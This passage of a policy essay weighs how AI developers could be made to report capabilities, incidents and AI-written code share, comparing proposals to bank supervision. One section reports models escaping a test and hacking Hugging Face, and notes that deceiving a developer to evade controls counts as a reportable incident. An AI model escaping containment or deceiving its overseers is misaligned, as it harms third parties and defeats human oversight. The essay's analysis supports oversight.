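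The penalties are also much lighter than in banking. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer required to submit the internal-use summaries. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. Because the state has no examiners for AI developers, these employees may be its best way of learning that a summary is wrong.

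An advantage of public duties is that outsiders can see when a company misses one. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This is an allegation, not a court's finding. But if OpenAI had instead failed to submit a confidential summary, a watchdog could not have made the allegation, because it would not have known the summary was missing.

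### A hack below the threshold

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and will have 72 hours in New York, but the definition is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

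A disease law written like this would have doctors report an outbreak only after it had hurt enough people. If one escape in a hundred injured somebody and officials heard only about injuries, they would get their first report after about a hundred escapes, on average. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't shorten that wait. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

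### Scores on a fixed calendar

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants developers to publish their highest internal benchmark scores at regular intervals, for example every three months. Cotra's reasoning, as Mogensen and Stockton summarise it in *Beyond benchmarks*, is that companies usually announce scores when they release a model, so a company far ahead of its rivals could release slightly better products while keeping its real progress secret.

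If developers had to report their best score as of the last day of each quarter, with 30 days to file, the newest public figure would be between 30 and about 121 days old, with an average of 76. If the measure doubled every 129 days, as METR's time horizon has, the true figure would typically be about 1.5 times the published one, and at most about 1.9 times. Monthly reports with a ten-day deadline would reduce the typical gap to about 14%. If developers only had to report when they released a model, the gap would have no upper limit, because a company can keep a model internal for as long as it likes.

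In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that companies should make disclosures closer to when they notice a new capability. That could give an earlier warning, but the company would decide what counted as new. Reporting on a fixed schedule would work well alongside this rule, because a company would have to report even when it thought nothing had happened, and a missing report would be a reason to ask questions.

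Even under a calendar rule, a developer could delay testing its strongest model until after the deadline and truthfully report an older model's score. The rule would therefore have to require a test of the strongest model trained by the deadline, and an auditor would have to check the developer's training and testing records.

Cotra also wants to know the share of a company's code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Suppose AI writes 90% of the changes at two companies. At the first, people review everything, while at the second, AI reviews two-thirds of what it writes. The usual headline figure is 90% for both, but Cotra's figure is 0% for the first company and 60% for the second.

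That better indicates how much of the process no longer involves people, though a company could inflate it by splitting trivial edits into many small changes, or lower it by having someone glance at each one. Cotra would also like companies to run randomised trials of their internal AI tools to show whether the extra automation speeds up the work.

### Pooled figures or a confidential agency

Companies may not want to publish such figures. Cotra discusses an alternative in which they send their data to a third party, which publishes an anonymous figure for the whole industry. Cotra doubts this would protect them, because there are so few companies that people could guess which was which.

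An average of a few companies' figures can reveal individual ones. If three companies report an average of 40%, a company whose own figure is 20% can work out that its rivals' figures add up to 100%. If one rival has said publicly that its figure is 30%, the other's must be 70%. The average is also the wrong statistic for anyone worried about the frontier, because it hides how far ahead the leader is. Publishing only the highest figure would fix that, but everyone would try to guess whose it was.

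Another option is a government agency that collects the data in confidence, much as a central bank can compel financial institutions to provide information. Cotra sees the appeal but thinks public disclosure would probably be more useful. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter and need open discussion to interpret them. A small agency without enough technical staff might interpret the evidence too slowly, or fail to convince others when it raised the alarm. Cotra asks how governments could have contained Covid-19 if nobody else had seen the data.

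The pandemic offers some support for this view. Outside researchers could correct the UK government's estimate of how fast cases were doubling in March 2020 because they had case data from several countries. But public data did not lead to a quick decision, so publication alone does not guarantee a timely response.

Security is the best reason for confidentiality. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a country trying to overtake the leading developers would want to steal their newest internal models rather than wait for public ones. Its spies would learn from a published score which company to target, and when. Rivals could also learn that an expensive line of research had worked, or feel pushed to cut corners to catch up. Some findings are dangerous to publish at all, such as the steps by which a model helped to design a weapon. A company might report these to an examiner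 in confidence but leave them out of anything public.

These arguments apply much more strongly to details than to scores, because a score on a fixed set of programming tasks reveals little about how a company trained its model. Bank supervision already combines public returns with confidential examinations, and a similar split would resolve much of this conflict. Developers could publish a few standard scores every quarter and show an examiner the model, the test records and any dangerous results. If a breakthrough were so big that even the score was sensitive, the developer might be justified in briefly delaying publication, as long as it told the examiner immediately.

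An agency would also need a secure legal basis. A 2023 order by President Biden required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026). The auditors under the new accord can't easily make up for the loss of that requirement, because the companies choose them. Banks hire their own auditors too, but supervisors also send examiners.

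### Cost, premature standards and misleading scores

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation, CGTN reports. Cost is a weak objection to publishing scores that a company already calculates. It is a stronger objection to requiring tests on long tasks, where people may have to review many runs by hand, and to having different rules in every state. California and New York use the same size and revenue thresholds, which reduces duplication, and both allow federal rules to replace some of their reporting requirements. But a developer operating in both states will still have two incident deadlines to meet.

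A more serious worry is that governments will fix standards too early. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify* that acting prematurely could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. They favour laws like SB 53 because the reports they require provide evidence for later rules. AEI likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

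Reporting rules can also go out of date, as the published stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. A law that named one benchmark would be useless once most models scored close to 100%. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must reconsider who counts as a frontier developer, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A more flexible law would set the duty to report and the schedule, and let a technical body change the tests, running the old and new ones side by side for a few quarters.

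Developers could also fairly object that a single score misleads. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted runs that broke the rules. That is a good reason to require the test conditions, the number of attempts and the excluded runs alongside each score. But publishing nothing would leave people to rely on the figures that companies choose to announce.

### What would follow a bad result?

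In the 2009 US bank stress test, the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that needed it. Even in ordinary times, US law requires supervisors to restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls below each fixed level, and normally to close it or find another solution within 90 days once its capital is critically low. AI has no equivalent of these triggers, and it isn't obvious what measure should take the place of capital.

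The simplest backstop would be to delay a release. The European Commission can require a developer to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. SB 53 does not let California halt a release, and the White House accord gives no one that power, though Basu notes that it mentions possible future laws or regulations.

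California can fine large AI developers that break their own published frameworks. If a company writes that it will pause when a model passes some threshold, that promise is legally enforceable. This gives companies good reason to promise little. They can also change their frameworks later, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Delaying a release does little to prevent theft of a model, or harm from one that is already dangerous inside the company. The remedy for those risks would be tighter security, fewer users or a halt to internal use, and at present the developer would mostly decide whether to take these steps. A delay also achieves less if a rival is about to release something similar.

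AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for example, could use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to it. Suppose they find 1,000 serious flaws 30 days before release and can fix 20 a day. On the release date 400 would remain, so the developer would have to wait another 20 days. With funding for enough engineers to fix 34 a day, it could release the model on time. Such funding is probably the closest equivalent to the Treasury's capital, and it would give developers less reason to hide a high score than a rule whose only consequence was a ban would.

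Customers would have to report how much they depend on AI, because developers don't know how well their customers would cope without it. The California and New York laws deal with harm that a model causes, not harm from losing access to one. EU financial firms already have to keep a register of their technology suppliers for supervisors. Hospitals and other essential services could do the same for AI, as long as they named the underlying model, since two suppliers may be selling access to the same one.

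The backstop could then be spare capacity. In the earlier example of a thousand insurers, a backup supplier big enough to serve them all would cut the shortfall by 160,000 claims. If each unsettled claim costs $50 and there is a 5% chance of such a failure each year, the extra capacity would be worth $400,000 a year. No single insurer would have much reason to pay for capacity that mostly protected the others, but an insurance supervisor could require all of them to contribute.
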